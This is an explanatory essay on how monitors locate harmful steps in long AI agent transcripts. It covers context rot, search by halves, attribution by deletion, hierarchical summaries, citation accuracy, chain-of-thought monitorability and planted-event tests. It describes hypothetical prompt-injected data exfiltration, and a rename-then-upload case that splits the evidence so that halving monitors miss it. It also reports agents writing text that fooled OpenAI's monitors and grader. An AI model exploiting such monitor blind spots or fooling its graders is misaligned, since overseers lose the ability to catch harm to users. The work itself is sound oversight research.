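Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Each model had to answer a question using one sentence in a long text, which was tested at eight lengths. Models that could answer when the text was short did worse as the researchers added irrelevant material. Chroma sells software that retrieves relevant passages for language models, so it has an interest in this result, but it published its code.

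Accuracy fell faster as the text got longer when the question and the answer were less similar in meaning. Distractors, sentences on the same subject that didn't answer the question, also lowered accuracy, and their effect grew with length. Both findings matter for monitoring because a question such as "did the agent leak anything?" has little in common with the wording of an upload command, and the overnight run may contain dozens of permitted uploads. The position of the answer in the text made no notable difference in this simple task.

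*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) tested four open models on extended searches for information. As the context grew, the models more often gave up or settled early for an uncertain answer, and experiments that pruned the context linked this behaviour to the accumulated text. *Classifier Context Rot* found that frontier models used as monitors also miss more in longer transcripts.

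Length can also change which reading procedure works best. In Who&When, reading step by step gave the best step accuracy. In TraceElephant, whose runs are mostly longer, reading all at once reached 28.1% and reading step by step only 16.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the context grew too long for the model to handle well in the later rounds. Reading step by step also takes a lot of computation. In the overnight run, the monitor would have to read about 527 million tokens to reach the upload at step 1,451, unless the system reused its computation for the earlier text.

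In one of TraceElephant's three systems, step accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may look sensible until something fails much later, whereas a late error often leaves a visible contradiction nearby. This would make early errors harder to find however well the model reads the transcript.

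### Searching by halves

Binary search can help with the length problem because it halves the remaining text each round. With 1,024 segments it needs ten rounds, so it is just as sensitive to wrong answers as the ten pooled tests fixed in advance. If each answer is right 95% of the time, the search succeeds about 60% of the time. Taking the majority of three independent answers per round raises that to 93%. To get independent answers, the developer would need different models or at least different ways of presenting the text.

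Published results are far below this. Binary search found the right step in 3.4% of runs in LongRCA Bench and 12.9% in TraceElephant. DAAF reports that on Who&When, binary search found the right step in 12.07% of runs from hand-built systems and 0.79% (a single run) from automatically generated ones.

We can estimate how reliable each answer was from the LongRCA result. An average run of 156 steps takes about 7.3 halvings to search. If every answer were equally reliable, a success rate of 3.4% would mean that each was right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would raise 63% to only 69%, and the success rate of the whole search to about 7%. Repetition helps much more when the individual answers are already good.

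The first answer is probably the least reliable because the first question covers the most text, and a mistake there discards the half that contains the event. Checking the final segment partly solves this, since the search can return to a rejected half if that segment contains nothing suspicious. The check also helps when the transcript contains no event, because a search that must always choose a half will still end on some segment.

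Halving also fails when no single half contains the evidence. Suppose an agent renames a file of customer records to "test_data" at step 300 and uploads "test_data" at step 1,700. If the transcript is split at step 1,000, the first half shows a file being renamed and the second shows an upload of what looks like test files. Neither half looks wrong without the other, so even a perfect reader has no reason to choose one over the other. The hotel example has the same problem, because a reader who sees only the later planning can't tell that the prices were per night. A milder problem occurs when each half contains a separate event, since either half is then a correct answer and the search finds one event but never looks for the other.

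Even when halving works, it saves less than it appears to. Testing a pool of 500 blood samples costs about as much as testing one, but a language model has to read every token in the half it is judging. On the overnight run, the rounds cover 1 million tokens, then 500,000, then 250,000 and so on, about 2 million in total, or 6 million with three answers per round. Reading 100 segments of 10,000 tokens separately takes 1 million tokens, keeps each prompt short and gives every segment a score. This method still misses evidence spread across segments, unless a later stage brings the best candidates together, as RCTA does.

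### Tracing an output by deletion

Sometimes the reviewer already has the harmful step and wants to know what led to it. She can ask a model to explain, or she can test possible causes directly by removing parts of the transcript and measuring whether the upload command becomes less likely.

The method starts from an output, such as the command, and divides everything before it into $n$ passages. It then works as follows:

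1. Choose a random subset of passages to keep. Let $z_i$ be 1 if passage $i$ stays and 0 if it goes.
2. Give the monitored model the remaining text and calculate the probability $p$ that it would produce the same command. Convert this to log-odds, $f(z)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which keeps changes visible when $p$ is close to 0 or 1.
3. Repeat this for many random subsets.
4. Fit a simple sum to the results:

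$$f(z)\approx b+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i z_i.$$

The weight $w_i$ estimates how much passage $i$ contributed to the command.

Removing passages in random combinations can reveal causes that removing them one at a time would miss. Suppose two web pages both contain the instruction to upload the files. The log-odds of the command are 2 if the agent has read either page or both, and -4 if it has read neither. Removing only one page leaves the log-odds at 2, so neither page appears to contribute. But across all four combinations, the log-odds average 2 when the first page is present and -1 when it is absent. The difference, 3, is the first page's weight, and the second page has the same weight by symmetry.

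The sum is still an approximation because it treats two copies of an instruction as twice as persuasive as one. Here $b$ is -2.5, so the fit predicts log-odds of 3.5 with both pages present, but the true value is 2.

ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) uses this approach with a fitting method that sets most weights to zero. If only a few passages matter, it can find them with far fewer measurements than there are passages, and as few as 32 gave useful results in experiments. For the upload at step 1,451, removing each earlier step in turn would require processing about a billion tokens. Thirty-two random deletions that each keep half the text would require about 12 million, but with 1,450 steps to choose from, they could identify only a few strong influences.

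TracLLM, from 2025, adapts the search to long contexts. It scores groups of passages, keeps the groups that contribute most, splits them and repeats. If it keeps five groups and splits each in two, it needs about 80 group scores for 1,024 passages. Because it keeps several groups at each step, it can follow two causes at once, which binary search can't. It can still take hundreds of seconds for one output.

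AttnTrace, also from 2025, avoids most of this computation by using the attention weights between the output and the earlier text. It averages only the most strongly attended tokens in each passage, so the rest of a long passage doesn't dilute a short instruction. It also repeats the calculation on random subsets of the passages, because several relevant passages can split the attention between them. AttnTrace reports better accuracy than TracLLM with less computation. But large attention weights don't guarantee that a passage changed the output, so a reviewer should delete the top few candidates and check whether the output changes.

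All three methods can give too much credit to recent text. If the agent wrote "next, upload the archive" just before step 1,451, that plan may be enough to produce the command even if the hostile web page is removed from the context. The methods then give the plan a large weight and the page almost none. The reviewer has to trace what produced the plan, and perhaps repeat the process, until she reaches text that the agent didn't write.

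Deleting the web page from the log also leaves in place the files that the agent created after reading it and the later messages about them. Rerunning the agent from a suspected step is a more realistic test, because the later steps can change too. TraceElephant includes working copies of its agent systems for this purpose. Proposing candidate steps and then checking them by rerunning the system raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more of the 220 failures.

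## Summaries of transcripts and the references they keep

A developer with thousands of agent runs a day can't afford to have a model reread them all for each new question, so monitors often work from written summaries. A one-page summary can cover most of what an agent did overnight, but it may not show a reviewer where to look in a million-token transcript.

### Summarising the summaries

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site, or from a click farm that fakes clicks to defraud advertisers. A classifier that reads one interaction at a time can't tell which, because each click looks the same. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described how Anthropic dealt with this:

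1. A language model summarises each interaction separately. The input can be hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and the summary is a few hundred tokens. The prompt asks for the user's intent, any real-world outcomes and details such as the languages used.
2. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user. It writes a report with a breakdown of the types of usage, an analysis of possible harms and citations to representative interactions.
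3. The prompts also define tiers of harm, with examples, and the model assigns a tier. Human reviewers use the tiers to decide what to open.

The reports can reveal patterns even if the summaries are poor. Suppose 50 of a user's interactions belong to a click farm, and each summary independently has a 10% chance of mentioning a suspicious detail. The report's author then sees five mentions on average, and the probability of seeing at least one is $1-0.9^{50}$, or about 99.5%. At the same rate, a single harmful upload would have only a 10% chance of being mentioned.

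To validate the method, members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They rated each summary's accuracy and completeness as "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No". Of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 96% were rated "Yes" or "Mostly" for accuracy, and 98% for completeness. The standard was whether a summary was good enough to judge harm, and "Mostly" allows minor omissions, so a summary could get a high grade even if it omitted when things happened.

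The reports on whole users were harder to validate. Reviewers read a report, and if they agreed that it suggested a violation, they opened the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues call the reports highly reliable but give no figures for them. The procedure is good at catching exaggeration but weaker on omissions, because a report that leaves out the harmful part looks innocent, so reviewers don't open the interactions behind it.

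### What each level loses

The same method could condense the 2,000 steps of the overnight run. Summarizing every 20 steps would give 100 summaries, summarizing those in groups of ten would give ten longer-range summaries, and a last pass would combine the ten into one. If every summary has 300 tokens, the final one has 0.15 tokens per step.

Suppose each level keeps a given detail with probability 0.9, independently of the others. After three levels, the detail survives with probability

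$$0.9^3=0.729,$$

or about 73%. If each level keeps it with probability 0.7, only 34% survive. To keep 90% through three levels, each level would have to keep about 96.5%.

Some details are much more likely to survive summarization than others. Suppose half of them are so striking that every level keeps them, and each level keeps the other half with probability 0.8. The first level still keeps 90% of details on average, and 76% survive all three levels, slightly more than the 73% that would survive if every detail had a 90% chance at each level. But only 51% of the less striking details, which probably include file names and step numbers, survive.

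Summaries can also easily lose the order of events. "The agent deleted the old backups and asked the user for permission" is true whether the agent asked before or after deleting them. A report organised by type of activity, like Anthropic's, can separate consecutive events and group events that happened hours apart.

However, summaries can bring together evidence that a search by halves keeps apart, such as the renaming of the customer file to "test_data" at step 300 and its upload at step 1,700. The two events first appear together in the prompt for the final summary. The model can connect them there only if both have survived two levels of summaries with the file name intact, which has a probability of $0.9^4$, or about 66%.

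### Summaries for a stated question

The summariser should know what the reviewer wants to find, because a reviewer can rely on a compressed record only for questions its author anticipated. A general 300-token summary of 20 steps has an average of 15 tokens per step. If the reviewer wants to know whether the agent sent data outside the company, the summariser can cover 18 steps of code editing in one sentence and leave over 100 tokens for each of the two steps that used the network.

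Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, can question agent transcripts separately and then analyse the answers together. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* gives the example of asking, for each transcript, whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist and, if so, which ones and why. A later step groups all the answers by root cause. In a worked example with 100 transcripts, a small model writes one or two sentences about the mistakes in each, and a single call to a larger model sorts the 100 summaries into categories.

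A summary written to answer a narrow question can leave out anything the question doesn't cover. Anthropic reduces this risk by prompting the summariser to flag overtly harmful use even if it isn't on the list of harms. The system flagged attempts to buy explosive precursors, which weren't on the list. A developer could similarly ask for one extra line on anything unusual in each segment, though the summary would still omit events that looked ordinary at the time.

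### How references restore a location

A reference links a claim in the summary to a message in the transcript, using the message's number or a quotation from it. Readers can then find the original message even when the summary is short.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built Inspect Scout with Meridian Labs. According to AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, it can analyse thousands of transcripts in parallel. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* explains how it produces references:

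1. The software numbers the messages as M1, M2 and so on.
2. The prompt asks the model to explain its answer and include the numbers of the messages it relies on.
3. The software finds those numbers in the explanation and stores the permanent identifier of each original message with the result.

If a transcript is too long for the model's context window, Scout splits it into segments that each fill at most 80% of the window and asks the model the same question about each one. Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* explains that message numbering continues across segments, so each number refers to only one message. A "reducer" then combines the answers, for example by returning "yes" if the answer for any segment was "yes". Like taking the maximum score over tokens, this rule raises more false alarms on longer transcripts, but each "yes" comes with message numbers, so a reviewer can dismiss a false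 alarm quickly.

When Docent builds summaries in several steps, each step can cite only the items in its own prompt, according to Transluce's *Docent Agent*. A step that receives 100 summaries can cite those summaries but not the messages they cite. To reach the messages, a reviewer has to follow the citations back through the analysis plan, which Transluce calls the audit trail.

The alternative is to carry the original step numbers up through every level. For the upload, this might look as follows.

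| Steps covered | Claim | References |
|---|---|---|
| 1,441–1,460 | The agent packed customer files into an archive and uploaded it to an outside address | 1,450 and 1,451 |
| 1,401–1,600 | The agent edited code and sent customer files to an outside address | 1,450 and 1,451 |
| 1–2,000 | One transfer of customer data to an outside address | 1,451 |

The last level of summary dropped step 1,450, but a reviewer who opens step 1,451 and reads a few steps on either side will find it. Reading nearby steps won't turn up the hostile web page from step 1,200. A summary can connect that page to the upload only if an earlier level recorded what was on the page.

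If a model copies step numbers from one level of summary to the next, it may get some wrong. At 98% accuracy per level, about 94% of references are still correct after three levels. A program can track references more reliably by giving each claim an identifier and storing which lower-level claims it came from. The model then only selects the claims it used, and the program looks up the step numbers.

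Step numbers and quotations work best together, because a program can then confirm that the step exists and contains exactly those words. With only a number, a program can't detect a plausible mistake, and a quotation alone may match many places, since an agent can run the same test command 40 times in a night.

### How often references are right

Dubois and colleagues report that models scanning transcripts sometimes claim to find content that clearly isn't there. They advise making the model cite the relevant passage, for example by line number, and say this reduces the false claims, but don't say by how much. The closest measurements come from medicine and question answering, where a reference can fail in several ways.

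A model may leave out a reference or misquote its source. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models were asked to support clinical claims with exact quotations. The table counts only citations attached directly to the claim.

| Model | Claims with a citation | Claims with an exact quotation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 50.1% |
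| GPT-4.1-mini | 47.7% | 34.4% |

More than a quarter of GPT-4.1-mini's cited claims had no quotation that matched the source. This matters because developers often choose cheaper models to read every run. However, GPT-5-mini, also a small model, supported 99.1% of its claims with exact quotations.

An exact quotation can still fail to support the claim it is cited for. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations to real papers in AI agents' answers to biomedical research questions. A judge model rated 37.4% of the cited papers as supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as the wrong paper. A second judge rated 10.6% as the wrong paper. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support elsewhere in the papers.

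*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues found 50% to 90% of responses from seven models weren't fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. The two figures are compatible, because a response with five statements would contain at least one unsupported statement 83% of the time if the errors were independent. The paper also describes work by Van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside a model that answers from retrieved documents and found that separate processes determine whether it adds a citation and where the statement comes from. A neatly formatted reference is therefore weak evidence that the model used the passage it cites.

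Citing an exact passage is also harder than citing the right document. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) tested a method that aligns a model's citations with the closest matching passages. It raised Qwen's passage-level score from 6.18 to 24.23 and lowered its document-level score from 58.08 to 49.25, which was still about twice the passage-level score. The paper also tested writing the answer first and then attaching the most similar passage, but that passage often wasn't the one that best supported the claim. In the overnight run, matching by similarity could attach a claim about the harmful upload to one of dozens of permitted uploads with nearly identical commands.

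None of these tests used agent transcripts. A monitor's task is easier in one respect, because it chooses from numbered messages in its own prompt instead of having to find a paper. But neighbouring steps in a run resemble one another more than most papers do.

Checking the references takes fairly little reading. If the final summary of the overnight run makes 20 claims, a second model could read the cited step for each claim, plus the five steps on either side, to check whether they support the claim. That comes to 110,000 tokens, or 11% of the run. Reading only the cited steps would take 1%.

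Such checks can't find an event that the summary leaves out, because there is no claim to check. Anthropic's random samples help find repeated behaviour. If 10% of a user's interactions belong to a harmful pattern, a random sample of 20 includes at least one harmful interaction 88% of the time. But if only one step in 2,000 is an upload, a random sample of 20 steps includes it 1% of the time.

### Removing location on purpose

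Sometimes a developer doesn't want a summary to lead back to its source. In December 2024, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a system that Anthropic uses to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. A model notes the topic of each conversation, software groups similar topics, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Four measures protect privacy:

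- The prompt for the conversation summaries tells the model to omit private information.
- The system discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations.
- The prompt for the group descriptions again tells the model to omit private information.
- A model reads the finished descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains some.

Clio preserved the general topics of conversations well. It assigned 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, the final descriptions contained no private information.

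But the second measure would remove a single conversation about a serious attack, if the first hadn't already. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't identify rare behaviour of this kind, and that its privacy measures limit how much detail it can provide.

Leaving references out of the summaries seems worthwhile for research on general usage. Most of the people in the data are not suspected of anything, and an analyst who studies how they write job applications doesn't need to know who they are. References would make the summaries more dangerous if they leaked, and would let curious staff look up individual users. Without them, however, the analyst can't open the conversations behind a surprising description to check its accuracy.

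Anthropic makes the opposite choice for safety investigations, omitting the minimum group size and the final audit and letting authorised staff trace the results back to accounts. One investigation found many accounts requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff established that the accounts were coordinated and removed them, which they could do only because the results led to particular accounts. Restricting access to this version protects most users' privacy, but users have to trust Anthropic to enforce the restrictions.

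### Monitors that see part of the record

References can point only to what the summariser received. Scout leaves out system messages by default, and a developer can also exclude reasoning or tool calls. In the AI Liar test, only the system prompt revealed that an answer was a lie, so a scanner with the default settings would not receive the evidence. Excluding tool calls would remove the upload.

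In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, compared monitors that saw three versions of a run:

- only the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers;
- only its actions, meaning tool calls, tool results and the final answer;
- everything.

Each monitor's score is the share of positive cases it caught multiplied by the share of negative cases it cleared. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 95% scores 0.76, and random guessing scores 0.25. GPT-5 Thinking, used as the monitor, got middling scores when it saw only the model's actions, much better scores when it saw only the model's reasoning, and the best scores when it saw everything.

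Part of the gap comes from the questions the monitors are asked. In one test, a patient's self-diagnosis appears among the symptoms, and the monitor has to say whether the self-diagnosis influenced the model's answer. The final answer may be the same either way, so the reasoning is the natural place to look. An upload command is an action, so a monitor without the reasoning would probably lose less when looking for an upload than when determining why the agent did it.

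One exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the least informative reasoning of the models tested but did relatively well when the monitor saw only its actions. More text can also mislead a monitor. During OpenAI's own training runs, text in an agent's final response fooled the monitors in a small number of cases. Guan and colleagues think the agent probably wrote it to fool the model grading its work.

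*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that monitors did much worse when they saw only actions. It tested models that pass each token through the same layers several times. In several examples, more passes led to shorter final answers that omitted the cue behind the answer, so even a better monitor couldn't have recovered the cue from them. The reasoning still mentioned it.

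Many outside monitors get a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text. Guan and colleagues excluded the Gemini 2.5 and 3 and Claude 4 models from their comparison because the developers give customers only summarised reasoning, so their results don't show how much a monitor loses by reading a summary. The provider adds this level of compression without knowing the monitor's question, so the loss could be large when the relevant evidence is a brief remark. OpenAI has since released datasets and code for many of these tests, and other researchers could use these to measure the loss on models whose full reasoning is available.

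A monitor should at least record whether it read full, summarised or redacted reasoning. Scout has distinguished the three since a release in April 2026, according to Meridian Labs (2026). If a scanner finds no sign of intent in redacted reasoning, the reviewer should give that result almost no weight.

### What each entry in a summary should contain

The upload's entry in a one-page summary needs most of the following fields for a reviewer to get back to the upload itself. The program can store them alongside the text, so they don't have to make the page longer.

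| Field | Entry for the upload | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent sent customer files to an outside address | Tells her what to verify |
| Run and message identifiers | The run's name and the permanent identifier of the message | Still work if a later scan numbers the messages differently |
| Event step | 1,451 | Opens the right place |
| Supporting steps | 1,450, where the agent packed the files | Shows what was in the archive |
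| Quotation | The upload command, copied exactly | Lets a program check the step number |
| Count and order | Once, after the agent packed the files | Separates one event from a pattern |
| Outcome | The server confirmed the transfer | Shows how urgent the case is |
| Question | Did the agent send data outside the company? | Shows what the summariser was looking for |
| Material read | All tool calls, summarised reasoning, no system prompt | Shows what the summariser could have missed |
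| Checks | Quotation matched, and a second model agreed with the claim | Tells her how far to trust the entry |

The program should also store a short entry for every segment in which the summariser found nothing. Otherwise the reviewer can't tell whether steps 1,181 to 1,200 looked harmless or never reached the summariser. With 100 segments, that adds at most 100 lines, and she needs to see them only when she suspects the summary has missed something.

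## Testing whether a monitor can locate what it reports

A summary entry that names step 1,451 is only useful if monitors of that kind usually name the right step. To measure how often they do, testers need runs in which they already know the answer, and the easiest way to get such runs is to plant the event themselves. A test then goes as follows:

1. Fix the unit and the rule for the right answer, for example "the step whose command sends the data out".
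2. Plant a signal at known places, and keep some runs without one.
3. Compress every run exactly as the monitor would in normal use.
4. Ask the reader of the compressed view for the place, and allow the answer "none".
5. Score the answers.
6. Run controls to check that right answers come from the signal and not from something else.

Testers should choose the unit and the scoring rule before they see any answers, because otherwise they can make a poor result look good by accepting near misses.

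### One altered sentence among ten

Research on introspection, which tests whether a language model can report changes to its own activations, offers good templates for such a test. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, first released in December 2025, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a numbered list of ten short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly." While the model read the list, they added a vector for a concept such as "origami" to its activations on one sentence, without changing the text. They then asked which sentence contained the "injected thought" and took whichever of the ten numbers the model scored highest as its answer.

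They did this ten times for each list, with the vector on a different sentence each time. If the vector doesn't affect the model's answer, the model gives the same answer all ten times and is right exactly once. Its accuracy is then 10%, even if it tends to pick the first sentence or an unusual one. Any accuracy above 10% must come from the vector.

Accuracy was 88% when Hahami and colleagues added the vector at layer 2 with a strength of 5, 76% at layer 3 with the same strength, and 65% at layer 4 with a strength of 8. At layers 11 to 20, it was no better than chance. The researchers think the model needs many layers to turn the added vector into an answer. In a version with five sentences and the vector at layer 2, the right answer emerged gradually between layers 4 and 20. A vector added at layer 20 may leave information about its location that the model has too few remaining layers to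 use, so a low score there doesn't show that the location was lost.

The 88% is also the best of 77 combinations of layer and strength. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, a follow-up by Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), reports a best result of 100% and an average of 16.8% for an 8B Llama model. Anyone who tests a monitor at many settings should also report the average, or choose the setting on one set of trials and measure accuracy on another.

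The December experiment included a yes/no version, which asked whether the model had detected an injected thought at a given sentence. Accuracy reached 97.3% after an adjustment for the model's usual preference for "no", but this reflected only a general shift towards "yes". At layer 0 with a strength of 5, the injected vector raised the score for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on control questions like "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" Asking which sentence contained the injected thought avoids this problem, because a general shift towards "yes" doesn't favour any one sentence.

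In a third version, Hahami and colleagues added the vector to two sentences at different strengths, asked the model which was stronger, then swapped the strengths and asked again. Accuracy reached 83%, against 50% by chance. A model that always answered "sentence 1" would score only 50%, because the swap makes that answer right once and wrong once in each pair of trials.

### Clean trials and controls

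The ten-sentence prompt states that one sentence has an injected thought, but a monitor usually isn't told whether there is anything to find. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues therefore included trials without a vector and allowed the answer "none". They listed ten words and, in the other trials, added the vector at one of them. The table shows the results when the labels were the digits 0 to 9, in order or shuffled.

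| Model | Right place, in order | "None" on clean trials, in order | Right place, shuffled | "None" on clean trials, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 96.7% | 44.5% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 70.0% | 35.7% | 13.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 93.3% | 62.4% | 90.0% |

With shuffled labels, Llama picked the right place more than three times as often as chance, but it also picked a place on 26 of the 30 clean trials. Without the clean trials, Llama would have looked like a weak but useful detector.

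Thirty clean trials are enough to reveal a failure that large, but not to establish a low false-alarm rate. With letters as labels, Gemma correctly answered "none" all 30 times. A model with a false-alarm rate of 9.5% would do the same one time in 20. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean trials without a false alarm.

Zou and colleagues also screened the words for position preferences. They made each model choose which word had been altered when no vector had been added, dropped the words it favoured, and formed groups of ten words that it chose about equally often.

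Another control tested whether the models were noticing an odd word. The researchers replaced one of the ten words with the word for the concept, such as "origami", and left the activations alone. The models named that position in only 1.0% to 10.7% of trials.

They also replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same length. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 6.7%, and the models named a place about as rarely as they did on clean trials. This comparison favors the concept vectors, because the researchers had kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in earlier trials and had chosen the layer and strength to suit concept vectors. The random vectors went through no such selection. The selection also means the accuracies in the table are for signals these models were already known to locate easily.

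*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, November 2026) found a much smaller difference. It used nine sentences and tested OLMo 3 32B, which has public training checkpoints. With the vector added at layer 6, the model located concept vectors 42.8% of the time and random ones 32.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. The test had no "none" option, which may explain part of the disagreement between the studies.

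Rubin and colleagues also trained linear probes to find the altered sentence. With no vector added, a probe should score 11.1% by chance, but on the trained model it scored 14.1% at a point 256 tokens after the list, and they couldn't find out why. With a strong vector, it scored 14.8% at the same point, which is 3.7 percentage points above chance but only 0.7 above the score with no vector. Testers should therefore compare a monitor's score with its measured score on clean runs, and not only with theoretical chance.

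The model that answered had its full activations in all these experiments, so the results can guide the design of a test but don't show what a monitor could locate from compressed activations. Rubin and colleagues' probes come closest to that case, because each reads only one activation. But the list had only nine short sentences, and in the main experiment the added vector was four times as long as a typical activation.

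### Planting an upload in a long run

To adapt the design to the overnight run, testers could take ten harmless runs of similar length, choose 20 places in each, and make a separate copy of the run for each place with an upload command inserted there. This gives 200 runs with known answers, and all 20 copies of a run are the same apart from the upload. The wrong answers are neighbouring steps from the same job, so this test is harder than choosing a turn from ten unrelated ones.

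If the monitor reads activations, testers have to rerun the model on each edited text so that later activations carry traces of the upload, as they would in a real run.

Testers can check whether the compressed view depends on the order of events before they ask a reader anything. They swap two segments of the run, recompute the view and compare it with the original. If the two views are identical, no reader who has only the view can tell which segment came first. A list of counts, such as "41 file edits, 12 test runs, 1 upload", is always identical after a swap.

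The segments shouldn't depend on each other. For example, if an upload comes before the step that packed its archive, a summariser may mention the contradiction, which would change the view for a reason that wouldn't arise in a real run.

If the views differ, the test is less conclusive. A language model may word its summary differently each time, and even activations can vary slightly. When Rubin and colleagues repeated some of their runs, the new activations didn't always match the saved ones within the tolerance they had set. Testers should therefore also recompute the view several times without a swap to measure this variation.

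A real difference may also be too small to be useful. Suppose 70% of summaries mention the upload before a test failure when the upload came first, and 40% do when it came second. If nothing else in the summaries differs, a reader can do no better than trust the order of mention. The reader will then be right 70% of the time when the upload came first and 60% of the time when it came second, an average of 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

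### Lost information or a weak reader

When a monitor names the wrong step, compression may have removed the information needed to locate the right one, or the reader may have failed to use it. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) divides a monitor's shortfall into information missing from its input, knowledge the reader lacks, and information the reader fails to use. Testers can estimate some of this shortfall by giving the same runs to several readers. The figures below are invented and describe a test in which the reader has to name one of 20 segments.

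| Reader | What it gets | Right segment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed guess | Only the usual positions of such events | 15% |
| The monitor | The summary | 40% |
| A reader trained on other planted runs | The same summary | 55% |
| A reader with the full record | The whole transcript | 70% |

The monitor scores 25 points above the fixed guess by reading the summary. Another reader scores 15 points higher than the monitor from the same summary, so the monitor misses at least that much. A reader of the full record scores another 15 points higher. Compression may explain this last gap, but a better reader of the summary might close some of it.

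The fixed guess is necessary because events aren't spread evenly. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) reports that decisive errors in the Who&When dataset tend to come early, so a monitor that favours early steps has an advantage there even if it doesn't use the log. The paper also describes sets of runs built so that most of the errors are in the first, middle or last third. A monitor that relies on usual positions should do well on one of these sets and badly on another.

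The full-record reader's accuracy isn't an upper limit, since language models often read long transcripts poorly. A short summary that includes the right step number could produce better answers than the transcript itself. Testers should therefore also check directly whether the planted step is still in the view. If the summary doesn't mention the upload, the compression lost it. If the summary cites step 1,451 but the monitor answers 1,460, the monitor made the error.

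In LongRCA Bench, the set of long failed runs, Zhang and colleagues similarly checked their own method, which retrieves candidate steps before choosing one. The candidate search improved retrieval of the right step more than it improved the final answers. Even when the method had retrieved the right step, it often answered incorrectly.

The experiments with altered sentences show how much of a failure can be due to the reader rather than to missing information. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, a small part of the total, OLMo's own answers were at chance, while a linear probe on a single activation found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time. In the finished model, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. With the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the probe scored 83.1% and the model 37.7%. Training on examples of the task can also improve the reader. In the follow-up by Hahami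 and colleagues, it raised a 1B Llama model's average accuracy from 9.6% to 60.6%, where chance was 10%. If a monitor hasn't been trained on its compressed view, its failure is therefore weak evidence that the view lacks the location.

A trained reader needs its own controls. Rubin and colleagues retrained their probe with shuffled labels, which left nothing to learn, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 12.0%. They also trained probes on numbered sentences in networks with random weights. These probes scored 20.6% to 28.9% on new numbered text, but only 11.1% to 12.2% after the researchers removed the numbers. A reader trained on one log format may fail in the same way on another, even if the location information is still there.

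### Scoring an answer

Suppose the upload is at step 1,451 and the monitor ranks steps 1,449, 1,200 and 1,451, in that order. Whether this counts as a success depends on the measure.

| Measure | Definition | Result | Blind guess among 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hit | The top answer is the right step | Miss | 0.05% |
| Hit within a window | The top answer is at most five steps away | Hit | 0.55% |
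| Top-k, with k = 3 | The right step is among the first three answers | Hit | 0.15% |
| Distance | Steps between the top answer and the right one | 2 | About 600 on average |

A hit within five steps is the most useful measure when a reviewer will read a few steps on either side of the reported step. Top-k is better if she will open every candidate, because the candidates may be far apart. A system that automatically blocks one action needs an exact hit.

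Measuring distance gives partial credit for near misses, but a few bad misses can dominate the mean. If four answers are one step off and a fifth is 1,000 steps off, the mean distance is 200.8 and the median is 1. Distance is also undefined when the monitor names no step, so a monitor can improve its average by giving no answer on hard cases. Zhang and colleagues remove that advantage in their hit rates by counting a missing or invalid answer as wrong.

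When the answer is a span of text, the usual measure is overlap, the length of text in both spans divided by the length in either:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If the upload command takes up tokens 701 to 750 and the monitor highlights tokens 721 to 800, the spans share 30 tokens and together cover 100, so the overlap is 0.3. A 15-token highlight entirely inside the command would also have an overlap of 0.3. Reporting the fraction of the command that is highlighted distinguishes the two cases, because it is 60% in the first and 30% in the second.

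### Detection and location in one score

A monitor that detects 90% of harmful runs and names the right step in 60% of those it detects gets both right in

$$0.90\times0.60=54\%$$

of harmful runs. Either figure alone gives too favourable an impression. A monitor that flags only the 20 most obvious uploads in 100 harmful runs, and places 19 of them correctly, has a location accuracy of 95% but a joint score of 19%.

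The two separate figures are still worth reporting. A monitor that detects 60% of harmful runs and locates the harmful step in 90% of those also has a joint score of 54%, but it misses 40 of every 100 harmful runs. The first monitor misses only ten. It points to the wrong step in 36 others, but a reviewer still knows that those runs need a closer look.

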